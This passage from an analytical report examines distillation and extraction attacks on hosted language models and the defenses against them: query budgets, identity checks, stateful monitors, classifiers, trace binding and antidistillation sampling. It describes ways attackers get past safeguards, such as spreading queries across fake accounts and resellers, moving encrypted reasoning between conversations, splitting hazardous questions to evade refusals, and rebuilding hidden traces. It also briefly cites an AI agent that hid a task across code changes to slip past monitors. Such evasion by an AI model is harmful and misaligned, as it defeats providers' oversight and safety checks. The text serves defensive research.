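Later campaigns were larger or sent fewer queries per account. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such attack on Anthropic so far. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the letter's figures as about 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. The novices in Hong, Kleinman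 and colleagues' laboratory trial sent almost as many a day.

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 30 September 2026) describes an attempt to extract the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company noticed the first activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw about 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign.

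The 16,000 requests average about four per user over two days. If users sent similar numbers, halving the total would have required a limit of two requests per user over those two days, which would make the model useless to honest customers. The requests may have been less evenly spread. For example, 3,900 users could have sent one request each and the other 100 could have sent 121 each. But even those 100 users could have stayed within a limit of 100 requests a day.

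The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) points out in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* that 16,000 is the number of attempts, not successes. But the operators wouldn't have needed a high success rate. One success in 16 would have given them 1,000 reasoning traces, as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1.

All these figures come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders can't check the figures. OpenAI attributes a core part of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. The figures also cover only the campaigns the companies found. Those are probably the ones whose accounts had something visible in common, so the campaigns spread most carefully across accounts may be missing.

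Anthropic eventually worked out who was behind the queries it had answered. Accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated their traffic, and metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But a query budget works only if the provider makes these connections before the accounts have collected enough answers to copy the capability. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running, yet the campaign still totaled more than 13 million exchanges.

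### Customers hidden behind other customers

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on distillation that names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February disclosure. According to the agencies, the companies reach American models through the developers' own services, through cloud platforms, and through aggregators, which pass requests to many providers and automatically hide details about the user. The companies also use "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that get around the ban on customers in China. The agencies describe shared premium subscriptions too, which create the opposite problem to Sybil accounts because many people use what looks like one customer's allowance.

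*Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (Remler and Hayum, 2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of someone who uses the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Each company sees only the queries sent through it, so a limit of 100 a day at each allows 300 in total. Amazon also promises its customers that it won't show their queries or the answers to the companies that developed the models.

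An aggregator such as OpenRouter sends its customers' requests under its own name. If a provider gives the aggregator one customer's budget, thousands of people have to share it. If the provider sets a much larger budget, a distiller can use as much of it as the aggregator permits. The aggregator knows which of its accounts sent each request, but has no obligation to tell the provider.

Transfer stations replace the user's identity and network address and mix distillation queries with ordinary requests for code or translations. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its regular operating expenses. The model's provider still receives the text of every query, since the model can't answer without it.

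Another allegation by Anthropic makes it even harder to say whose budget a query should count against. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports the company's claim that Chinese AI labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts to forward their customers' prompts to Claude, then presented the answers as their own. China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the claim, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

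If the claim is true, the people who typed the questions didn't know they were using Claude, and the account holders were fictitious. The lab relaying the questions could keep all the answers, so a budget should limit the lab's total queries. Because ordinary customers wrote those queries, they would also look like ordinary use.

The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs might reveal a team sharing one subscription, but they would miss an account that sends four requests in two days. The agencies also advise companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, and alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

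In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls the agencies' accusations groundless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, calls the accusations smears and credits China's progress to self-reliance.

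Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that China's foreign ministry didn't respond to the specific claims about each company, the routes or the shared subscriptions. As far as Stan knew, the companies hadn't either. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge that the companies used fake accounts.

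The advisory contains at least one mistake. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

### Identity checks and approved resellers

Providers have responded by making accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says were the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has improved its signup controls and now bans linked accounts in groups, at a rate of thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Since 20 November 2026, it has also required businesses to get its approval before giving other people direct access to its models.

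OpenAI can hold an approved reseller responsible. It could, for example, require each reseller to limit each customer's queries and tag them with a code that stays the same for that customer. But a reseller's customers can open several accounts too, and transfer stations are unlikely to apply for approval. A company that only uses OpenAI's models to power features in its own app doesn't need approval, so a distiller might use an app as a front.

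Identity checks are probably most useful against amateurs working alone, who would need to buy or borrow someone else's identity after a ban. A large company can use its employees' genuine documents. If companies can still get thousands of verified accounts, checks on every user would mostly burden people who pose no threat.

Identity checks would reduce privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political views, and a provider that linked every question to a passport would create a record that thieves could steal or a government could demand. People without the right documents would lose access. Redwood Research's proposal to check passports only for a separate biology service would spare most customers, but it would still link biologists' questions to their identities.

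A provider can count a person's queries without knowing who the person is. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s, would let an authority check someone's passport once and issue 100 tokens that a provider can verify but can't trace to that person. If each query required one token, a single budget could cover several providers. But people could sell their tokens, and the provider couldn't audit a person's query history because it couldn't tell which queries came from the same person.

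### Sharing evidence between companies

Anthropic and OpenAI say they share technical signs of distillation with other AI companies. Sharing can expose a campaign that looks small to each company separately and can stop a banned distiller from moving to another provider.

Remler and Hayum say legal uncertainty slows this cooperation. Companies worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what American providers may disclose about their customers. The Act makes an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far this covers sharing across the industry. Remler and Hayum want the US government to issue guidance permitting companies to share account details, network addresses and behavior patterns connected with distillation, but not the content of prompts.

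They also propose a shared database of hashes, or scrambled codes, of suspicious prompts, modelled on one that technology companies use to remove terrorist material. If two companies record the same hash, they know they have received the same prompt, and neither has to show it to the other.

Distillers can get around exact matching by changing a few words, since an ordinary hash then changes completely. Anthropic says the prompts it saw arrived in tens of thousands of variations. Companies could use a hash that gives similar codes to similar texts, but those codes reveal more about what customers wrote. Even with an ordinary hash, anyone with access to the database can guess a prompt's wording and check whether a customer sent it.

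A budget that covered several companies would require them to share much more information. To know when someone had reached the limit, they would have to exchange running totals for every customer, including the great majority they have no reason to suspect.

### Models that need no account

Account limits don't apply to open-weight models. The three agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Johnson describes Moonshot's Kimi as an open-source model. If the agencies are right, people without a Claude account can already use some of the abilities that Anthropic's account limits are supposed to protect.

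Remler and Hayum point out that other developers can also distill from the copy. Anthropic would have no record of this later copying, even if it identified all its own customers correctly. Better accounting would protect only the abilities that open-weight models still lack.

### Testing how many accounts count as one

A provider could test whether it attributes queries to the right person by paying outsiders to open 1,000 accounts through its own service, cloud platforms and resellers. The testers would split a harmless distillation project among the accounts and pool the answers. Before the accounts reached their limits, the provider's staff would try to work out which ones belonged together.

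If the staff sorted the 1,000 accounts into ten groups and gave each group one budget of B queries, the testers could send 10 × B queries. If the staff could link only enough accounts to get down to 900 groups, the testers could send 900 × B, and the budget would be almost useless. The provider would also have to count how many honest customers it had grouped by mistake, such as students who share a university network.

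The number of unlinked accounts testers could get would depend on how much they could spend. If testers with $1,000 got no more than two or three, a per-person query budget could work against most amateurs. Testing whether it works against companies would require far more money and testers who could recruit real people with genuine documents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published only totals for past campaigns, from which outsiders can calculate averages. If they published how many queries each fraudulent account sent and how many each honest customer sends, researchers could work out how much of a campaign a given cap would have stopped and how many honest customers it would have cut off.

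## Whether auditing can tell extraction from ordinary use

A provider that doesn't know how many accounts a person has can still inspect the queries sent from each account. If people extracting a model's abilities send queries that honest customers rarely send, the provider can close their accounts long before they use up a query budget.

An auditor may be a person, a program or another AI model. A single request and its answer may be enough for it to spot an attempt to get a hidden reasoning trace. In a whole conversation, it can notice a user moving towards a dangerous subject in small steps. An account's history lets it piece together a question that the user split across conversations, and links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, let it do the same for a question split across accounts.

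OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, separates protecting individual requests from investigating coordinated campaigns. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the checks on individual requests cover both the model's answers and anything it passes to outside software, where its reasoning could leak.

The wording of a request often doesn't show its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum lists five common methods of distillation and warns that each has innocent uses, which makes detection difficult. For example, a distiller and a company deciding which model to buy might both ask a model to grade another model's answers and explain its criteria.

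### Early detectors

*PRADA* (2018) presents a detector that checks for an unnatural pattern in how much a customer's queries differ from one another. Suppose a service identifies road signs in photographs. The differences between an ordinary customer's photographs should roughly follow a bell curve. A copier who makes artificial pictures by altering earlier ones in fixed steps produces too many differences of similar size. PRADA applies a standard statistical test for a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

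A copier can restore the curve by adding dummy queries, but these use up a query budget. In one test on road signs, an attack of 6,680 queries needed 41,160 dummies to escape detection, which made it about seven times as long. Under a lifetime cap of 10,000 queries, that copier could make only about 1,400 useful ones. Some copiers could instead change their step size, though their copies might be worse.

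Later methods of copying weakened detectors of this type because, as *D-ADD* (2025) explains, their queries lack the unusual spacing that PRADA looks for.

Other monitors estimate how much a user could have learned, as Dziedzic and colleagues did with the running total that set the difficulty of their puzzles. *QUEEN* (2024) describes a defense that controls how many sensitive queries a service answers honestly, and relates that number to how accurate a copy can become. The defense can also return scores that push the copy's training in the wrong direction. These methods suit models that choose from a fixed list of answers. It is much harder to say which queries to a language model are sensitive, because it has no such list.

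### Queries that look honest

Cryptographers have studied whether a copier's queries have to look unusual. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, imagine a biologist, Alice, whose laboratory experiments anyone can watch. She wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity without letting the observers learn it too, or even find out which hypotheses she is considering. Alice corresponds to someone copying a hosted model, and the observers correspond to the auditor.

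The definition requires the learner to find, with high probability, a rule almost as accurate as the best one in the class she is considering. It also requires that some fast program, given only random examples, can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no fast observer can tell from the real one. The auditor therefore learns nothing useful from the real record beyond what random examples would have provided.

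Canetti and Karchmer achieve this for a model like the one described earlier, which reports whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones. In their version with 10,000 positions, about 100 are secret and 1% of the answers are wrong. A copier can find the secret positions by flipping one digit at a time, but an auditor would notice the pairs of nearly identical queries.

In one possible disguise, the copier first sends many random strings. It then adds several of them together, digit by digit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. It flips the digit under test and a few others at random, and sends the result. Because the copier knows which strings it combined, it can predict the answer it would get if the tested digit didn't matter, and compare that with the actual answer. The random flips and wrong answers make each comparison unreliable, so the copier repeats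 the test many times.

The auditor sees only another random-looking string. To work out which earlier strings were used to make it, the auditor would have to solve a form of Learning Parity with Noise, which cryptographers believe no fast method can do. On that assumption, Canetti and Karchmer also give a covert method for learning decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple tests.

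Karchmer applied this to defenses in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defense tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reproducing the model. Karchmer proved that no efficient observational defense can be sound for models that a moderate-size decision tree can compute if it meets even a basic form of completeness. The proof assumes a strong version of the claim that Learning Parity with Noise is hard. The copier in the proof doesn't need to know how the defense works and can choose all the queries in advance.

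Both results concern simple functions, not language models. An attacker on a language model would have to imitate real customers' text, which is much less regular than random strings. Under the theorems, disguising the queries can also multiply their number by a large factor, so a query budget might still stop the attack. A defender can also use evidence outside the queries, such as payment details.

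In practice, distillers may not need such a disguise. Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learning is meaningful only when a learner can't learn efficiently from random examples. The student models in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments learned useful skills from ordinary chemistry questions. If a distiller asks the same kinds of questions as honest chemists, an auditor who reads each question will find nothing wrong.

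### Following a sequence of questions

Someone seeking hazardous knowledge has less freedom, because the answers to the parts of a split question have to add up to the forbidden answer. Brown and colleagues, whose decomposition attacks got past GPT-5's refusals, also designed their benchmark to test detection. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a defender monitors the attacker's stream of queries to the safeguarded model.

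Their attack evaded detectors that judge one prompt at a time. They report that stateful defenses, which also consider earlier queries, show promise against this kind of misuse.

A simple stateful monitor could keep a score for each account. Suppose a certain kind of chemistry question is 1.2 times as likely to come from someone planning an attack as from an honest customer. One such question means almost nothing. But 50 of them, if each counts as independent evidence, multiply the odds of an attack by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. The score is

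S = Σ log [P(query | extraction) / P(query | ordinary use)]

where the sum runs over the account's queries. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a set level. Questions that are more typical of honest customers lower the score, so an attacker can hide by asking many of them, at the cost of more queries. An attacker who spreads the 50 questions over 50 accounts raises the odds for each account by a factor of only 1.2.

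The probabilities are hard to estimate, and the questions are rarely independent. A student who asks 50 chemistry questions for one course has a single innocent reason for all of them, so multiplying together the odds for each question would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

More history helps a monitor only if the monitor uses it well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that just saw more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

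Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker can use a new identity for each request. Each defense could refuse at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces of work that attackers need, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten defenses either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many innocent requests, including one that knew exactly which piece of work each request was for. Defenses could be useful when the attacker's requests stayed in persistent, recognizable groups, so the auditor's main difficulty was grouping the requests.

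### Checks now in use

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to company figures reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits.

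Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two-stage screening in a system designed to stop jailbreaks. A classifier that read both the user's messages and the model's replies cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more computing power. Anthropic therefore added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. If the first stage flags 5% of honest users' exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of honest users' exchanges. At those rates, the second stage processes only about one exchange in 20, but attacks that the first stage misses never reach it.

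Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. That figure covers several defenses together, including changes to how the service handles reasoning traces, so it doesn't show how much the classifier contributed. Anthropic would also have difficulty counting data taken in campaigns it hasn't noticed.

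A request for hidden reasoning is easier to recognise than ordinary distillation. Xu gives the example of asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, which few honest customers need to do. A classifier accurate on such requests might do much worse on a distiller who asks for help with normal programming tasks and keeps the answers.

Providers can look for distillation that looks like ordinary use by tracking how traffic changes across accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, the accounts involved moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try new models quickly, but thousands of unrelated accounts would be less likely to switch together.

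OpenAI was removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number grew sharply over the summer of 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the company didn't publish how often it blocks legitimate requests by mistake. Without that figure, a large number of bans could mean either good detection or many errors.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, for all reasons, in the first half of 2026 (*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded. The successful appeals amount to about 0.4% of the bans, but some honest customers may not have appealed, and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals.

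### Ten extraction requests in a million

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare extraction is. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an extraction attempt. A million requests then contain ten attempts and 999,990 honest requests. The classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 honest requests and can correctly flag at most ten, so at least 99% of its alarms are false. In general, the chance that a flagged request is an extraction attempt is

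πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, c is the share of attempts the classifier catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Here, even perfect detection gives a figure of only about 1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* explains that a provider can afford to stop or review only a small part of its honest traffic, and so should judge a monitor by how much it catches at a chosen false-positive rate.

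False alarms are a smaller problem when extraction is common. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of almost 3 million a day. If a provider handled a billion requests a day, 3 million would be 0.3% of them. A classifier that caught half of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 1.5 million correct alarms and about a million false ones, so three alarms in five would be correct. Attempts to get hazardous knowledge are probably much rarer, which makes them harder to pick out.

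Pooling the alarms from each account can help a great deal. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account makes all ten extraction attempts. The classifier catches half of all attempts and makes its mistakes independently. The provider reviews an account only if it has enough alarms:

| Alarms needed for a review | Honest accounts reviewed, on average | Chance of reviewing the extractor |
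|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 950 | More than 99% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 83% |

With a threshold of four alarms, the provider would almost never flag an honest customer. But if the ten attempts came from ten accounts, each account's attempt could raise at most one alarm. The provider would then have to review about 950 honest accounts to find roughly five of the ten.

The classifier also tends to wrongly flag the same customers repeatedly. Suppose ten of the 10,000 accounts belong to companies that run automated tests, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests. This barely changes the overall false-positive rate, because these accounts send only 0.1% of the traffic. But each has about a 74% chance of reaching four alarms, so the provider would review about seven honest companies for every extractor. A provider should therefore measure errors per account, and separately for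 customers whose work resembles extraction.

Cornelißen describes a possible case of ordinary use being mistaken for extraction. In November 2026, an anonymous poster on Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models, and suspected that automated tests of its own product had prompted the accusation. Such tests send many similar requests and store the answers, as a distiller would. The poster published no evidence, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later.

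Several commenters suggested that someone might have stolen the company's access key. In that case, the auditor would have been right about the requests but wrong about who sent them. Stolen keys are a particular problem for budgets and audits because the thief's requests use up the owner's allowance and add to the owner's score.

The provider can reduce the harm from mistakes by responding in proportion to the evidence. Lowering an account's limit after two alarms harms an honest customer less than a ban would, and still slows a distiller. Anthropic's tighter limits for repeated attempts follow this approach. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so honest customers pay for some requests that were blocked by mistake.

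### The cost of keeping histories

An auditor can't connect a question from March with one from June unless the provider keeps some record of both. Full histories carry the same privacy risks as identity checks, and they would also expose companies' business plans and unpublished research. Some businesses buy access only if the provider agrees not to keep their requests or answers. A provider that agrees can still check each request as it arrives, but it won't have the records it would need to recognise a question split across several requests.

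The provider could keep only a score for each account and delete the text of the queries. In the chemistry example, the auditor needs only the running total to raise an alarm after 50 questions. But a human reviewer couldn't read the questions to see whether they came from a student, and the provider couldn't recalculate old scores when it discovered a new method of attack. A score can also be sensitive, since it might reveal that a company has begun work on a certain disease.

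The provider could keep the text of requests only briefly, or keep only the requests that raise an alarm. But an attacker who knew the retention period could wait for old questions to be deleted before asking more, and one who asked only harmless-looking questions would raise no alarm. Companies that insist on no retention could agree to keep their own logs and show them to an investigator if a dispute arose. Cornelißen advises customers to record the volume and purpose of their automated requests anyway, and to use separate access keys for testing. These logs could clear an honest company, but a company that was extracting capabilities could forge them.

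### Hiding test campaigns in real traffic

A provider could measure how well its auditors detect extraction by hiding test campaigns in real traffic. Independent testers would run campaigns that try to draw out hidden reasoning, collect answers to ordinary questions for distillation, or split hazardous questions into parts. They would vary the number of accounts and adapt when the provider banned one. The auditors wouldn't know which accounts belonged to the testers.

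The most useful result would be how many answers each campaign obtained before the auditors stopped it. If auditors usually recognised distillation within 1,000 answers, a provider could combine auditing with a fairly generous query budget. After a million answers, the student model might already have most of the ability.

The testers would also need a large sample of customers known to be honest, including companies that run automated tests, teachers who grade answers, and biologists. If an auditor flagged none of 300,000 such accounts, the provider could be about 95% confident that the auditor flags fewer than one honest account in 100,000. These customers would have to let someone check their histories, and those who require that no data be retained would probably refuse.

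## Revealing less per query and what it costs users

A distiller whose queries look ordinary may collect thousands of answers before an auditor notices. The provider can limit the damage by revealing less in each answer. Total leakage is at most the number of queries times the most that any one answer can leak, so cutting that maximum to a tenth protects as much as cutting the query budget to a tenth. Many honest customers would prefer less revealing answers to a smaller budget. A programmer who wants working code loses little when the provider hides the model's reasoning, but would soon run out of queries if the budget fell from 1,000 to 100.

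This helps only if it takes more from the distiller than from everyone else. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measures both sides. Distillation effectiveness is the student model's score with the defense divided by its score without it. Distillation cost is

1 − (teacher's score with the defense / teacher's score without it)

If a defense cuts the student's score from 60% to 30% and the hosted model's from 90% to 81%, effectiveness is 0.5 (the share of the student's score that remains) and cost is 0.1 (the share of the hosted model's score that is lost). The provider wants both numbers to be low.

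### Hiding reasoning and binding it to a conversation

Token probabilities are the easiest output to withhold, because most customers never look at them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) notes that many providers have restricted them because of the risk of extraction. This mainly hurts developers who used the probabilities to judge a model's confidence.

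Reasoning traces are more valuable, both to users and to anyone trying to extract a model's capabilities. Google showed Gemini's traces to users and then quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to the newsletter Interconnects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return summaries instead of the full traces.

Leaving a reasoning trace out of the answer may not be enough to hide it. Some services send the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Johnson, the operators of the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text, without breaking the encryption.

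OpenAI responded by binding each trace to its conversation. If a user or an agent edits an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) proposes binding traces to the user as well.

Binding has to cover every feature that handles a trace. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reports that a flaw in OpenAI's process for compacting conversations let researchers move traces from one model to another. OpenAI also scans what its models send to outside software, but *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) warns that legitimate planning tools may receive text that looks like reasoning, which makes false alarms likely.

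### What a reasoning trace is worth

Hiding the full trace protects a model only if a student model learns less from a summary, as happened in tests by Anthropic and OpenAI. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs, Anthropic reports that a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 repairs. OpenAI used two cybersecurity tests. Training on full traces gave 36.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 26.2% for summaries, and 38.4% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 30.6%.

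The order reversed on ExploitBench when the students were allowed only a little reasoning. Those trained on full traces scored 13.6%, while those trained on summaries scored 18.0%. A student trained on full traces may learn to reason at length and then reach the limit before finishing. The value of a trace therefore depends on how much computing power the distiller can use to run the copy.

Jiang tested a harsher measure, removing all the working from each answer. A student model trained on 10,000 stripped answers scored 31.4% on competition mathematics, while one trained on complete answers scored 67.8%. Its programming didn't suffer, probably because a correct program already shows how to solve the problem. Honest users would lose the working too, so someone who asked for help with a proof would get only the conclusion.

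A distiller can also try to rebuild the missing reasoning. Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a model to expand summaries into full traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They asked an ordinary open-weight model with 3 billion weights to fill in the steps missing from the summaries, without training it for the task. They then trained a student of the same size on the result.

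The student then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Companies commonly use this stage after distillation, but earlier studies of these defenses stopped before it. The table gives the students' average scores on two harder mathematics tests, alongside the laboratories' results.

| Test | Full traces | Summaries, or traces rebuilt from them | Ratio |
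|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 80.4% | 71.8% | 0.89 |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | 36.0% | 26.2% | 0.73 |
| ExploitBench, small reasoning allowance (OpenAI) | 13.6% | 18.0% | 1.32 |
| SEC-bench Pro (OpenAI) | 38.4% | 30.6% | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, before reinforcement learning (Javaheri and colleagues) | 13.1% | 10.4% | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, after reinforcement learning (Javaheri and colleagues) | 21.5% | 21.8% | 1.01 |

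Reinforcement learning without distillation gave 16%, so the rebuilt traces helped. Solutions the expander wrote without the summaries gave no gain. Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

Reinforcement learning alone can't explain why the laboratories found a gap, because O'Shei reports that OpenAI's student models also had a light version of it. But those models were trained directly on the summaries, so a distiller who expanded the summaries first might do better.

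The length of the traces may matter more. Claude's traces on the mathematics questions had a median length of 175 tokens, short enough for a summary to keep nearly everything. An agent looking for a software flaw may write many thousands of tokens, so a summary has to leave out much more. Even in mathematics, a small gap appeared after a second round of training on harder questions (24.3% for full traces and 22.1% for rebuilt ones). Summaries probably give little protection for short problems and more for long ones, but nobody has tested rebuilt traces on long cybersecurity tasks with a large student.

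### Text that trains students badly

A provider could show the model's reasoning but alter it so that student models learn badly from it. Antidistillation sampling does this as the model writes, favoring plausible words that are estimated to make a small stand-in student worse. Libon and colleagues report that in the original results, a 20% fall in the teacher's accuracy came with a fall of about 40% in the student's.

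Readers notice changes made to reasoning traces to hinder distillation. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes correct answers that followed incoherent or mixed-language reasoning. In *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), an AI judge rated traces altered by other methods 27% to 47% less natural than the originals. The paper's own method, which edits the reasoning after the model has found the answer, lowered the naturalness rating by at most 6%.

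Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) got the strongest results by having a second model rewrite the finished trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the teacher had 7 billion weights, the rewriter about 120 billion, and the three students between 1 and 3 billion. The researchers had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter. They trained stand-in students on traces rewritten under each instruction, measured how much accuracy the students lost, and gave the model the scores so that it could propose better instructions.

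The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% and left the students below 20% on both mathematics tests. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter was about 17 times as large and corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, and a cheaper rewriter might introduce mistakes.

Ma and colleagues also tested distillers who tried to get around the defense. Paraphrasing the traces made the students even worse, and so did a training method that emphasizes the most informative steps. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that a different defense, based on style changes, also worked against a stronger paraphrasing program. Neither set of tests included a distiller who discards the altered reasoning and writes new reasoning from the correct answer. Ma and colleagues say their experiments focus on ordinary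 training on the traces and that other methods need testing.

Cruder changes to the answers did little to hinder the student model in Jiang's experiments. The student scored 69.4% in mathematics when every answer was paraphrased as freely as possible, compared with 67.8% when the answers were unaltered. When the provider replaced 30% of its answers with deliberately wrong ones, the student became slightly worse at conversation, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. Honest customers would have received the same share of wrong answers. The wrong answers may have done so little harm partly because the student was already a capable model before training.

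### More queries undo weaker answers

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defense is meaningless unless it states how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions they have, and what the service lets them send and see. Earlier tests usually assumed that the attacker asks each question once and trains on whatever the service returns.

A repeat of the antidistillation sampling test used 5,231 school mathematics questions and a more careful attacker. The attacker first deleted repeated passages from the traces, which takes no extra queries, and the student model trained on them recovered much of its lost accuracy. The attacker then asked again whenever an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student's accuracy recovered almost fully at the three weakest of the five defense strengths tested. It rose by about another 5 percentage points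 if the service also let the attacker supply the first word of each answer. Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

This creates a problem for query budgets, because honest customers also have to repeat questions when answers get worse. If a defense lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and each attempt succeeds independently, the average number of queries per right answer rises from

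1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43

To leave honest customers no worse off, a provider has to raise their budgets by 29%, and the distiller gets the same increase. Libon and colleagues gave their attacker only as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers. At the stronger settings, that was enough for nearly complete recovery.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah (2026) likewise finds that students recover substantially more ability when they give extra weight to the most useful examples.

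The evidence on whether antidistillation sampling still works after reinforcement learning is more mixed than the title of Javaheri and colleagues' paper suggests. In their main test, a very small student scored 38.0% after training on normal traces and 30.7% after training on moderately altered ones. After reinforcement learning, both scored about 41%. But reinforcement learning without any distillation gave 40.3%, so distillation had added almost nothing for the defense to prevent. With a larger student, the damage remained after reinforcement learning. The student scored 27.9% with normal traces, 21.4% with altered ones and 24.3% with no distillation. However, the teacher lost 30% of its accuracy in that test, which few providers would accept.

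### How much extraction has fallen

Binding and scanning don't make the answers worse, and the companies report large effects. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, getting 1,000 traces would take about 1,850 attempts at the old rate and 500,000 at the new one. That is a much larger change than any provider could make by tightening a query limit.

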